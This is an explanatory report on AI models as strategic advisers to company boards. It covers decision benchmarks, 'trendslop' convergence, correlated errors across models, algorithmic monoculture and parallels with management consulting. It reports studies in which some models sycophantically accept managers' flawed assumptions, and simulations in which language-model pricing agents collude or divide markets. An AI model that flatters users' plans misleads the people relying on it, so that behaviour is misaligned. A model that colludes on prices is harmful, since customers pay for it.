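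The fixed rules beat every model, but the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers tried many versions of the rules in the simulation and kept the best one, an advantage the models did not have. A comparison with experienced managers would be more useful, but the researchers did not test any. The results also depend on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when run through their developers' own coding tools. And running a company through hundreds of small decisions is different from advising its board on one large one.

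Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, tested the steps of an executive decision separately. They gave nine models 50 invented business situations, first as text alone and then with charts added. Charts helped the models forecast risks and justify decisions to a board, with the average score for justification rising from 0.56 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all nine got worse at dividing a budget between business units, and the average score for that task fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

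This should worry directors, because the models made worse allocations when given more information but argued for them better. Board packs are full of charts, and directors usually see the argument more clearly than the calculation behind it. However, the result may be weaker than it looks. A program scored the answers partly on how well they used the evidence, so some of the improvement in the justifications may reflect the scoring method. Most of the nine models were also smaller or cheaper ones, with Claude Opus 4.8 the main exception.

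*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test called CEO-Bench, by some of the same researchers. A model had to move money between business units while its finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs gave conflicting advice. The models usually produced plans that met the formal constraints, but they had more trouble judging how bold to be. They sometimes followed one adviser or defaulted to caution when the situation was unclear. The researchers tried only five small or older models, once each on 13 scenarios, so the study can identify mistakes to watch for but can't establish how often current models make them.

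### Does the model tell executives what they want to hear?

Sycophancy matters more in strategy than in most other uses of AI, because executives usually have a favourite option when they ask for advice and often can't find out quickly that an agreeable answer was wrong. Training can encourage sycophancy if the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from 2025, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on 30 management scenarios. When a manager's instructions rested on flawed assumptions, some models challenged the assumptions and others went along with them. A company therefore can't assume that its model will object to a bad plan.

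The same researchers found that advice improved when a person first cleared up ambiguities in the question. The advice improved most at keeping to stated limits, such as a budget. Clarifying the question takes little effort, but a busy executive who types one line into a chatbot probably skips it. Clarification also wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because a clear question can still rest on a false assumption.

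A model's agreement can cost a company a lot even if executives give its advice limited weight. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic advice accounts for 25–30% of a manager's final decision. In the hospital-equipment example, suppose the chief executive expects the rival's cash flow to grow by 3% a year and an independent analyst would estimate 2%. If the chief executive gives the analyst's view a weight of 30%, the estimate falls to 2.7%, and the justified price drops from about $167 million to $159 million. A sycophantic model would repeat 3%, so the company could pay $8 million more. The chief executive would also feel more confident because the model's answer would seem like a second opinion.

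Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim suggest that a model may criticise a plan more freely than a junior employee, who may be afraid to contradict the chief executive, because it has no job to lose. When they asked GPT-4 to criticise a business school's plan for spending a $1 billion donation, it produced 15 objections, all of which they considered reasonable. GPT-4 objected because they asked it to. Objecting when an executive has asked for something else is a harder test, and some of the models that Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested failed it.

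Executives can test whether a model is just agreeing with them by asking it the same question in two new chats with the same documents attached, once as someone who wants to make the deal and once as someone who wants to reject it. If the recommendation changes with the stated preference, it gives them little reason to favour either option. If it stays the same, the model isn't just agreeing with the user, though it could still be wrong.

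### The gap between these studies and a boardroom

None of the studies above randomly assigned AI advice to the boards of large companies and compared their decisions. The Kenyan experiment measured real profits, but in very small businesses. The BCG consultants were experienced professionals, but they worked on a set case and had nothing to lose if the client failed. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price did not have to invest a company's money. Boards also debate as a group, work from papers that management has selected, and can ask for more information. None of the experiments reproduced these conditions.

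The experiments on advice to business owners and consultants are also dated, because they used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The results for 2026 models come from simulations, where nobody has to persuade colleagues or carry out a decision in a real company. Models that do better in simulations probably give better advice, but the battery simulation shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular kind of strategy.

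A trial that waited for acquisitions to succeed or fail would need hundreds of companies and many years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by scoring the forecasts that a strategy depends on. Before a board votes on buying a rival, they would collect separate estimates from the managers and an AI model of the probability that the regulator approves the deal within a year, that the rival's largest customer stays, and that first-year sales reach the target. They would score each forecast as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake results in a much worse score.

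If a few dozen companies recorded several forecasts per decision from both their managers and a model, comparing the two could be informative within a year or two. The comparison would show whether the model is better than the managers at predicting the facts on which the strategy depends, though not how the rejected options would have turned out. A company could start recording these forecasts at its next board meeting.

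## Do rival companies' strategies converge when they ask the same models?

Good advice can lose much of its value to a company when its rivals get it too. In tests, language models from different developers often recommend the same strategy and make the same mistakes. Rivals that follow the models' advice could crowd into one market, or all misjudge it in the same way. Researchers have mostly measured what models recommend rather than what companies then do, so it is much less clear whether this is happening.

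### Seven models and seven strategic choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether models fit their advice to the company's situation. They gave seven leading models seven basic choices:

- explore new businesses or exploit existing ones
- centralise decisions or decentralise them
- plan for the short term or the long term
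- compete with other companies or collaborate with them
- innovate radically or in small steps
- differentiate, by selling something distinctive, or commodify, by competing on low cost
- automate work or augment it, by giving workers AI tools

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They varied the wording of the question and the type of company, which could be a start-up or a conglomerate. If the models had been responding to each company's situation, their choices should have varied too.

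The University of Duisburg-Essen's study summary, *AI Strategy Consulting*, reports that almost all the models preferred differentiation to low cost, augmentation to automation, and the long term to the short term, even when the company's survival might depend on short-term measures. The models clearly disagreed only about exploring new businesses, which ChatGPT tended to favour and some others did not. When the researchers did not make them choose, the models often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product at the lowest cost. Strategy researchers consider such hybrids risky because they leave a company without clear priorities.

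The researchers call this pattern "trendslop". Levina, in a summary of the same title for New York University's business school, defines it as the tendency of AI "to opt for buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions". The proposed cause is the training text, which usually presents words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" favorably and "commodification" unfavorably. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations didn't test it, because they measured only the models' choices.

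Romasanta and colleagues report that better prompts and more detail about the company had only a limited effect on the recommendations. The newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief says that detailed context shifted them by about 11%, but does not explain how the researchers calculated this figure.

The study doesn't show that the popular options were wrong, because the companies were imaginary and had no results to measure. Companies that choose the same broad strategy can also still differ a lot. If two makers of hospital equipment both decide to differentiate, one might develop portable scanners and the other might offer faster repairs. Convergence is a bigger danger when the advice names a particular market or acquisition target. Dai and colleagues cite benchmarks in which models wrote coherent strategies but had difficulty finding a position different from competitors'.

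Models can agree on specific answers too. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. Computer science made up 90% of the answers about what to study. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund, which holds shares in many companies. The experiment is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, though an independent recount found the same pattern.

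The harm from such agreement depends on whether people are competing for the same thing. Millions of people can hold the same index fund without making it a worse investment for one another, at least up to a point. But if they all study computer science, they will later compete for the same jobs. Similarly, companies that choose the same market will compete for the same customers.

### Good advice and a crowded market

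Suppose two firms can each enter one of two markets, one worth $10 million in profit and the other $8 million. If both enter the same market, they share its profit equally. Both use the same model, which correctly identifies the first market as more profitable. If both follow this advice, they earn $5 million each, or $10 million in total. If they had received different advice and entered different markets, one would have earned $10 million and the other $8 million, or $18 million in total.

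The model's advice contained no factual mistake and was right for a firm acting alone, but it became poor advice when a rival received it too. The firms lose, but society may not, since customers in the first market may gain from having two sellers. Customers in the second market, however, have no seller.

A firm that knew its rival would enter the larger market could earn $8 million instead of $5 million by choosing the smaller one. But the rival may reason the same way, and if both choose the smaller market, they earn only $4 million each. Similarly, in Collier's experiment, telling the models to avoid the obvious answer moved them all to the same second answer.

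Chance would work better. If each firm independently chose the larger market with probability 2/3, they would end up in different markets 4/9 of the time, both in the larger one 4/9 of the time, and both in the smaller one 1/9 of the time. Their expected total would be

(4/9 × 18) + (4/9 × 10) + (1/9 × 8) ≈ $13.3 million

This is still well below $18 million, but it is better than always following the same advice. Collier also found that a model's answers changed when it was given a random number to choose with. But few boards would accept a strategy picked at random, even when it would serve them better.

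### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can lose overall by relying on the same advice, even when that advice is more accurate than what each firm could produce alone. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list. If both use the algorithm and it has underrated an excellent candidate, both are likely to miss that person, whom a second, independent ranking might have found.

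Let *U*<sub>A</sub> be the average value of the candidate the first firm to choose hires when it uses the algorithm, and *U*<sub>H</sub> the average when it uses its own ranking. For the second firm, the average is *U*<sub>AA</sub> when both firms use the algorithm, *U*<sub>HH</sub> when both use their own rankings, and *U*<sub>AH</sub> when the first uses the algorithm and the second uses its own ranking.

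Now take an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it doesn't care whether it uses it too. Since each firm is equally likely to choose first, this means

*U*<sub>A</sub> + *U*<sub>AA</sub> = *U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>AH</sub>

The left side is also the total value the two firms get when both use the algorithm. If both used their own rankings, the total would be *U*<sub>H</sub> + *U*<sub>HH</sub>. This is larger, because a rival with a less accurate ranking leaves better candidates behind, so *U*<sub>HH</sub> is greater than *U*<sub>AH</sub>. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but the total will still be lower than with two independent rankings. This happens because each firm considers the accuracy it gains but not the good candidates it takes from its rival.

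The proof requires that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates. It also requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on each list is better on average than the second. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. And if the algorithm is far more accurate than the firms' own rankings, both firms should use it and both gain.

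The losses in the paper's examples are also small. With three candidates, the total was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a later proof that the best possible total is at most twice what firms reach when they can choose freely between shared and independent rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The proof would still allow firms to lose half of what they could have earned, so the main reason for reassurance is Hedden and Raghavan's point that the gap is usually much smaller.

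The hiring model applies fairly well to acquisitions, because only one company can buy a given target. If every hospital-equipment maker's models leave the same promising firm off their lists, nobody makes an offer for it. The hiring model applies less well to entering a market, where several companies can make the same choice and then share the customers, as in the example with two markets. Losses from entering the same market can be far larger than 4%.

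### Twenty companies with the same wrong forecast

Shared advice can also stop companies' mistakes from cancelling out. Suppose 20 equipment makers each forecast demand and build factories to match. If their errors are independent, some will build too much and others too little, so the industry's total capacity will roughly match demand. If they all rely on the same overoptimistic forecast, the industry will build far too much.

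The size of this effect depends on how strongly the errors move together. Let each of *n* firms make an error with variance *s*², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The variance of the average error adds up *n* separate variances and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of firms:

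[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If 20 firms make independent forecasting errors, the variance of their average error is 5% of a single firm's. If the correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.6, it is 62% (0.6 + 0.4/20). If one firm's forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the industry's average forecast would typically be wrong by about 2.2 points in the independent case and 7.9 points in the correlated one. Averaging the 20 correlated forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would. Adding more firms barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below 60% of a single firm's.

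Greater accuracy could make up for this. Executives' errors are correlated even without AI, since they read the same news and often studied at similar business schools. If that correlation were 0.3, the variance of the industry's average error would be about 34% of a single firm's. A model that halved each firm's variance but raised the correlation to 0.6 would lower this to 31% of a single firm's original variance, leaving the industry slightly better off. The effect on the industry therefore depends on how much more accurate a model is than the judgement it replaces, as well as on how many companies use it.

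### Do models from different vendors make different mistakes?

Companies that use different models may still have this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

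Models from the same developer tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. If this continues, buying the best available model will make a company's mistakes more like its rivals'.

Some of this agreement isn't specific to AI. People also choose well-written wrong answers, so agreement above the level of random guessing is easy to reach. The 60% is also a rate of shared wrong answers, not the correlation *r* in the formula. A closer match for *r* comes from the researchers' test of 20 models that rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. But the researchers counted any difference from a human rating as an error. If the human rating was wrong, every model that disagreed with it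 appeared to make the same mistake, so the true correlation is probably lower.

A test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Many directors use more than one AI tool, and agreement among three chatbots gives them much less reassurance than agreement among three independent advisers would.

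Misconceptions shared across models weaken one of the best arguments for a shared algorithm. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, having all firms use an average of many separate rankings did slightly better than letting each firm use its own. But the errors in those simulated rankings were independent, and averaging does not remove a misconception that the models share.

Strategy questions rarely have a fixed set of options, so research on open-ended answers is relevant too. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models using 100 real requests that had many reasonable answers. The researchers scored how similar two answers were with software that turns the meaning of a text into numbers. For pairs of different models, the average score was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means practically the same. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly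 the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their score. Even answers that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported. Jiang and colleagues also did not collect answers from people for comparison.

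Some excess similarity remained after this correction, with the original pairs scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. There is good evidence that models have a narrower range than people on such tasks. We can only guess how far this extends to choosing an acquisition, because none of these studies asked models to do that.

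### Convergence is different from collusion

Two companies converge when they make the same choice because they received the same advice. Neither needs to know what the other is doing, and both may lose money as a result. Companies that collude hold back from competing and gain at their customers' expense. The use of AI models could lead to either convergence or collusion, but the two require different evidence and different remedies.

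Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. This seems to have been partly due to concern about price wars, since a seller that expects rivals to match any price cut has little reason to make one. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the central question of this research as whether such prices can arise without anyone designing the software to collude.

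Collusion can make companies behave less alike. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that decided how much of several products to sell divided the markets between them. In the example with two markets, the firms would also earn $18 million by secretly agreeing to take one market each. A regulator therefore can't determine whether companies are colluding just from how similar their strategies are.

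These experiments are weak evidence about advice to boards. The simulated sellers set prices repeatedly and could react to each other, whereas a company may choose an acquisition once in several years, and a person approves it. The results are more relevant to companies that let a model set prices without human approval.

### Reasons rivals might still choose differently

A model that reads a company's private data, such as customer contracts and cost records, could give advice that no competitor would receive. Neely reports that specific details about the user's situation changed the answers in Collier's experiment, and suggests that boards ask which parts of an AI-assisted strategy paper a competitor could not have generated that morning. Collier's result seems to conflict with the trendslop study, where context made little difference, but knowing that a company is a start-up is much less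 informative than knowing that its largest customer plans to leave. Private data probably does help companies get different advice if it bears on the decision, but they won't get that benefit if they mainly upload the same industry reports as their rivals.

Executives also ask different questions, whereas most of the tests gave every model the same prompt, which makes agreement more likely than in practice. Sycophancy may help keep companies' strategies different, since models will repeat chief executives' differing views back to them. This would not make the strategies better, and it would not work if executives were already enthusiastic about the same idea.

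Companies may be better protected if they use a model's advice selectively. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that share an algorithm and finds that overall results can improve drastically when firms consider each other's choices instead of simply hiring the highest-ranked candidates. Similarly, a company could use a model's list of acquisition targets to work out which firms its rivals will bid for, and then look elsewhere.

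Surveys differ on how often executives defer to AI. Only 1% in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey said they follow AI when it contradicts them. But in a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). The second survey's managers include some with no say in strategy, and trusting AI in general isn't the same as giving way in a particular dispute. Still, deference is probably more common than 1%.

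The best reason to expect rival companies' strategies to differ is that being different can be profitable. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when all of a firm's competitors rely on one algorithm, the firm can profit by finding information the algorithm lacks. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 game-theoretic model by Raghavan in which players benefit from being both accurate and different. A player may do better with a less accurate AI than its competitors', or with more randomness in its answers, than with the most accurate AI available.

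This incentive works only if a company knows that its rivals are getting the same advice. Directors who use personal chatbots often don't know what their own colleagues ask, let alone what their competitors ask. The incentive also works slowly for large investments, because a company may not discover that a market is crowded until it and its rivals have all built factories. Market pressure should therefore correct convergence in advertising or pricing much sooner than in acquisitions.

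### What is known about real companies

The studies of trendslop, correlated errors and open-ended answers measured the output of models. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a mathematical result about hypothetical firms. None of this work compared the strategies of real rivals before and after they began to use AI, so it shows how convergence could happen but not that it has.

In Digiday's *Marketing strategists search for a solution to AI’s all-too predictable outputs*, advertising strategists who use AI regularly say its ideas are too similar. Zoe Scaman, who runs a strategy studio, set up a version of Claude to criticise her work and says that about 80% of her writing doesn't survive it. These strategists noticed the sameness and worked around it, as the argument for selective use predicts. But their clients pay for originality. A finance team that wants a defensible growth forecast may find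 it reassuring when the model's answer matches everyone else's, and consultants have long sold companies a similar reassurance.

Even with good data, it would be hard to tell whether using the same models makes real companies' strategies converge, because rivals often make the same move for other reasons, such as a fall in interest rates or a new technology. AI is one such technology, and many of them are investing in it at once. Researchers would need to check whether investments became more alike among companies that started using models for strategy early than among similar companies that started later. That requires knowing when each company started, and many executives hide their use even from colleagues.

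## What does management consulting show about one adviser serving many rivals?

Companies shared advisers long before language models existed. Since the mid-twentieth century, a few consultancies have advised many of the largest companies, including direct competitors. They have made many clients more productive, but they have also spread management fashions, and one of the best-known firms worked for opioid makers and their regulator at the same time. The comparison with language models has limits, because a consultancy charges far more, more people witness its work, and it has paid heavily for harmful advice.

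### How a few firms came to advise big business

*Business Week* introduced its readers to management consulting in 1930, according to the historian McKenna's *The World's Newest Profession*. Two years later, James McKinsey's firm changed its letterhead from "certified public accountants" to "accountants and engineers", although it employed no licensed engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *True Tales of Consulting's Birth* (2006). There was one consultant for every 100 salaried managers by 1965 and one for every 13 by 1995. In 1993, AT&T spent more on consultants than on research and development, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rise of Management Consultants*.

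McKenna attributes this growth more to American regulation, which shielded early consultants from competition by other professions, than to the increasing complexity of business. Consultants usually cite complexity, but he points out that they gave the same explanation in 1969 as in 1999. He also attributes the growth to cost, because a consultancy that has solved a problem for one company can solve it more cheaply for the next, so buying the advice can cost less than working it out alone. Consultants are therefore worth hiring partly because they serve many companies in the same position.

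Consultants sold the multidivisional structure many times. Each division runs its own products and answers for its own results, while a head office sets overall strategy and divides capital among the divisions. Alfred Sloan used this structure at General Motors, where Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet and the other brands served different buyers. McDonald writes in *The Firm* (2013) that the structure made General Motors more agile than Ford, and that General Motors overtook Ford before the end of the 1920s. McKenna writes that consultancies then built profitable practices by installing the structure for other clients, and that in the 1960s they brought new organisational structures to European companies.

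General Motors' success doesn't prove that its divisional structure would work elsewhere. McDonald also credits Sloan with offering more choice and letting customers buy cars on credit, and a company that copied only the divisions got neither. But copying the structure did little harm to others who used it, because a company can organise itself into divisions without making divisions less useful to its competitors.

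### Why organisations copy one another

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued that sensible people make their organisations more alike by trying to improve them. They described three pressures that lead to this. A government or funder can push an organisation to conform. Managers who don't know what will work copy organisations that seem to be doing well. Professionals with the same training take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

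DiMaggio and Powell compared consultancies to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because consultancies spread "a few organizational models throughout the land". *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes the case DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, a New York public television station that had lost much of its government funding. WNET had many small, independent departments. Its consultants recommended more control from the top, partly to make the station look modern, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

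The admired solution at General Motors had given divisions more independence, whereas the one at WNET took independence away. The consultants may have fitted their advice to the client, but looking modern is a poor reason to reorganise. WNET is only one case, and the 1983 paper proposed hypotheses about copying but did not measure how much of it consultants cause. Executives who ask a language model what successful companies do could be copying in much the same way, without hiring a consultant.

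### What consultants do for their clients

The strongest evidence that advice can help comes from a randomised trial in India. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues describe giving free consulting to some textile plants and only a diagnosis of their problems to a comparison group. The trial involved only 17 firms, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*.

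Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full service. Quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants. Many owners had never heard of practices such as daily factory meetings, and apparently doubted that simpler ones, such as recording defects, would be profitable. The consultants spread good practice in this case, and firms that received only a diagnosis mostly failed to adopt the harder practices.

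A larger trial with 432 small and medium-sized Mexican companies also found higher productivity after a year and more employees several years later. These companies had more to learn than a large consultancy's typical client, which already has trained managers and modern systems.

Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer studied typical clients in *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025). Belgian companies must tell the tax authority how much they sell to each business customer, so the researchers could identify every Belgian client of ten large strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. They left out Deloitte and the other three big accounting firms, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work. They looked for companies whose spending on consultants jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its recent average. The 296 they found with enough data spent an average of about €600,000 in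 the year of the jump.

The researchers compared the clients with a group of companies that had never hired these consultancies, weighted so that the group's earlier results moved in parallel with the clients'. Over the next five years, the clients' value added per worker (roughly, sales minus bought-in goods and services, divided by staff) was 3.6% higher than the comparison group's. The standard error was 1.8 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 7.1%, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Average wages rose by 2.7%, and the researchers found no clear effect on profitability. Less productive clients gained more.

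These companies chose to hire consultants rather than being assigned them at random. As Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge, a board may hire a consultancy because it has just decided to reorganise, and the company would have become more productive anyway. They also included only companies that survived for four years after the jump, which leaves out any that consultants helped put out of business in that time. Still, the results fit the Indian trial reasonably well, with a smaller gain where managers had less to learn.

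Human advice may also help very small businesses. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (2026) estimates that one more hour with a publicly funded adviser in the United States raises a client's annual revenue by about 5.1%, or about $928 for the median client, whose revenue was $18,200. The AI assistant in Kenya had no detectable effect on average, but the two studies used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether people give better advice than models.

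None of these studies looked at whether rivals with the same consultant became more alike. The gains in India came from running factories better, and every mill in Mumbai can record its defects without reducing the benefit to the others. But advice on which company to buy or which market to enter loses value when rivals follow it too, so consulting's record is more reassuring about shared advice on operations than on strategy.

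### McKinsey's work for opioid makers

Between 2004 and 2019, McKinsey carried out 75 projects in the United States for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers, but McKinsey kept working for the company. In 2013, with sales falling, McKinsey advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" them by concentrating on the doctors who prescribed the most, some of whom were writing unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions. McKinsey presented the plan to board members from the family that controlled Purdue, and they enthusiastically approved it.

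McKinsey also worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates opioids. A congressional report counted 76 FDA contracts with McKinsey, worth $140 million, between 2008 and 2022, according to CBS News. At least 22 consultants worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, according to the same report, as quoted by the Seattle television station KIRO 7. McKinsey replied in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) that it had advised the FDA on administration and operations, not on regulatory decisions or particular drugs. McKinsey had told the FDA that it kept such work separate, but later admitted that it had not disclosed the overlap.

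McKinsey advised Purdue and other opioid makers. The documents it agreed to publish also cover its work for Endo, Johnson & Johnson and Mallinckrodt, according to Courthouse News. The published accounts of the settlements show that one adviser can serve several competitors and their regulator, but they don't show that McKinsey gave these companies the same strategy or passed secrets between them.

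In 2021, eight years after the "turbocharge" advice, McKinsey agreed to pay $573 million to 47 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to *AG Racine Announces McKinsey & Company Will Pay $573 Million*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia. Congress published its report on the FDA work in 2022. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay another $650 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop criminal charges if it keeps to the deal's terms for five years. The Department of Justice called this the first time a management consultancy had faced criminal responsibility for advice that led a client to commit a crime.

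The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) puts McKinsey's earlier settlements over Purdue at $989.9 million. Including the 2024 agreement, the total is about $1.64 billion, more than 17 times the roughly $93.5 million that Purdue paid McKinsey over 15 years. A penalty of this size should make consultancies more careful, but it came too late to influence the partners who gave the advice. McKinsey (2024) apologised and said that it should not have taken on Purdue's sales and marketing work.

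Investigators also found that records were missing. In 2018 a senior partner, Martin Elling, wrote to a colleague about "eliminating all our documents and emails", and a forensic examination later found that he had removed Purdue material from his laptop. He agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice. His message to the colleague survived because he had sent it to someone else, much as Kim's messages to his staff at Krafton survived after he deleted his ChatGPT logs.

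### Do executives hire consultants to justify what they have already decided?

McKinsey's early clients were often salaried managers who, unlike owners, could not justify a decision by saying that the company was theirs. McDonald suggests that this made them ideal customers. McKenna argues that consultants' most important role in the United States in the 1930s, and again in the 1990s, was to lend legitimacy, and that directors came to rely on outside professionals to reduce their own legal risk. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who do so.

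Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants whether consultants mainly help managers push through tough decisions they would like to make anyway. Of those surveyed, 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed. These are opinions from small samples, and the Belgian results can't be used to test them, because productivity may rise when a consultant's report helps a chief executive overcome resistance to a reorganisation, even if the consultant contributed no new idea.

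A shared adviser can make companies more alike even if executives mostly want it to endorse their own plans. An adviser can most easily defend a plan that resembles what respected companies already do, so seeking endorsement can lead companies to adopt similar plans. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts this conformity.

A language model will also supply reasons for a decision already made, and sycophancy makes this more likely. For now, its endorsement is less useful to directors than a consultant's, because lawyers doubt that section 141(e) covers reliance on it. The endorsement may still impress colleagues, though Kim's staff may have followed ChatGPT's plan only because he was their boss.

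### Where language models differ from consultants

The biggest difference between a consultancy and an AI model is scale. A consultancy has to find staff for every project, and two of its teams may disagree. The same model can advise many companies at once, and if its developer changes it, the advice to all of them can change overnight. The ten consultancies in the Belgian study began major projects at only about 300 companies that met the researchers' criteria, whereas more than half of the respondents to OnBoard's survey used ChatGPT for board work.

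Cost makes this difference larger. A typical Belgian client spent roughly €250,000 to €330,000 on strategy consultants in a year, and most engagements lasted a year or less. A chatbot subscription can cost tens of dollars a month, so an executive can consult a model on every decision without asking anyone to approve the expense. Cheap advice benefits companies that could never afford McKinsey, but a large fee makes colleagues ask what the company is paying for.

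AI models may keep rivals' secrets apart better than consultants do. Consultants remember what they learned at their last client, and clients depend on promises like the one McKinsey made to the FDA and broke. A model doesn't normally carry information from one customer's chat into another's, though the developer may be able to store, disclose or train on the chat, depending on the account. But rivals that use the same model can still end up with similar strategies, even if nothing leaks.

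Consultancies have more reason than AI developers to be careful, because bad advice can expose them to liability and damage their reputations, though often only much later. McKinsey paid settlements over its advice to Purdue. In the Krafton case, the court issued its orders against Krafton, and nobody sued OpenAI. AI developers' standard terms also typically limit what customers can claim from them. A consultancy depends on a fairly small number of large clients who talk to one another, while a developer with millions of users would probably lose few of them over bad advice to a dozen boards.

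Consultancies and AI models can both refuse to help. Consultants told Bijnens and colleagues that they turn clients away fairly rarely, usually because of conflicts of interest, ethical or reputational worries, or disagreements over fees. Although it could have refused the work, McKinsey did not stop advising on opioids until 2019, 12 years after the guilty plea. ChatGPT didn't refuse to help Kim either. A developer could make its model decline a type of request from every customer at once, whereas a consultancy can't turn away its competitors' clients. But a harmful business plan is hard to recognise when most of its steps are legal and the person asking leaves out the motive.

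Consultants are easier to trace than chatbots. They leave invoices and presentations, their colleagues can testify, and the Belgian researchers could identify the consultants' clients from tax records alone. A chat log can be a more exact record than anyone's memory of a meeting, but only if someone keeps it and others know it exists. A company's accounts might show that it pays for ChatGPT, but not which decisions ChatGPT influenced.

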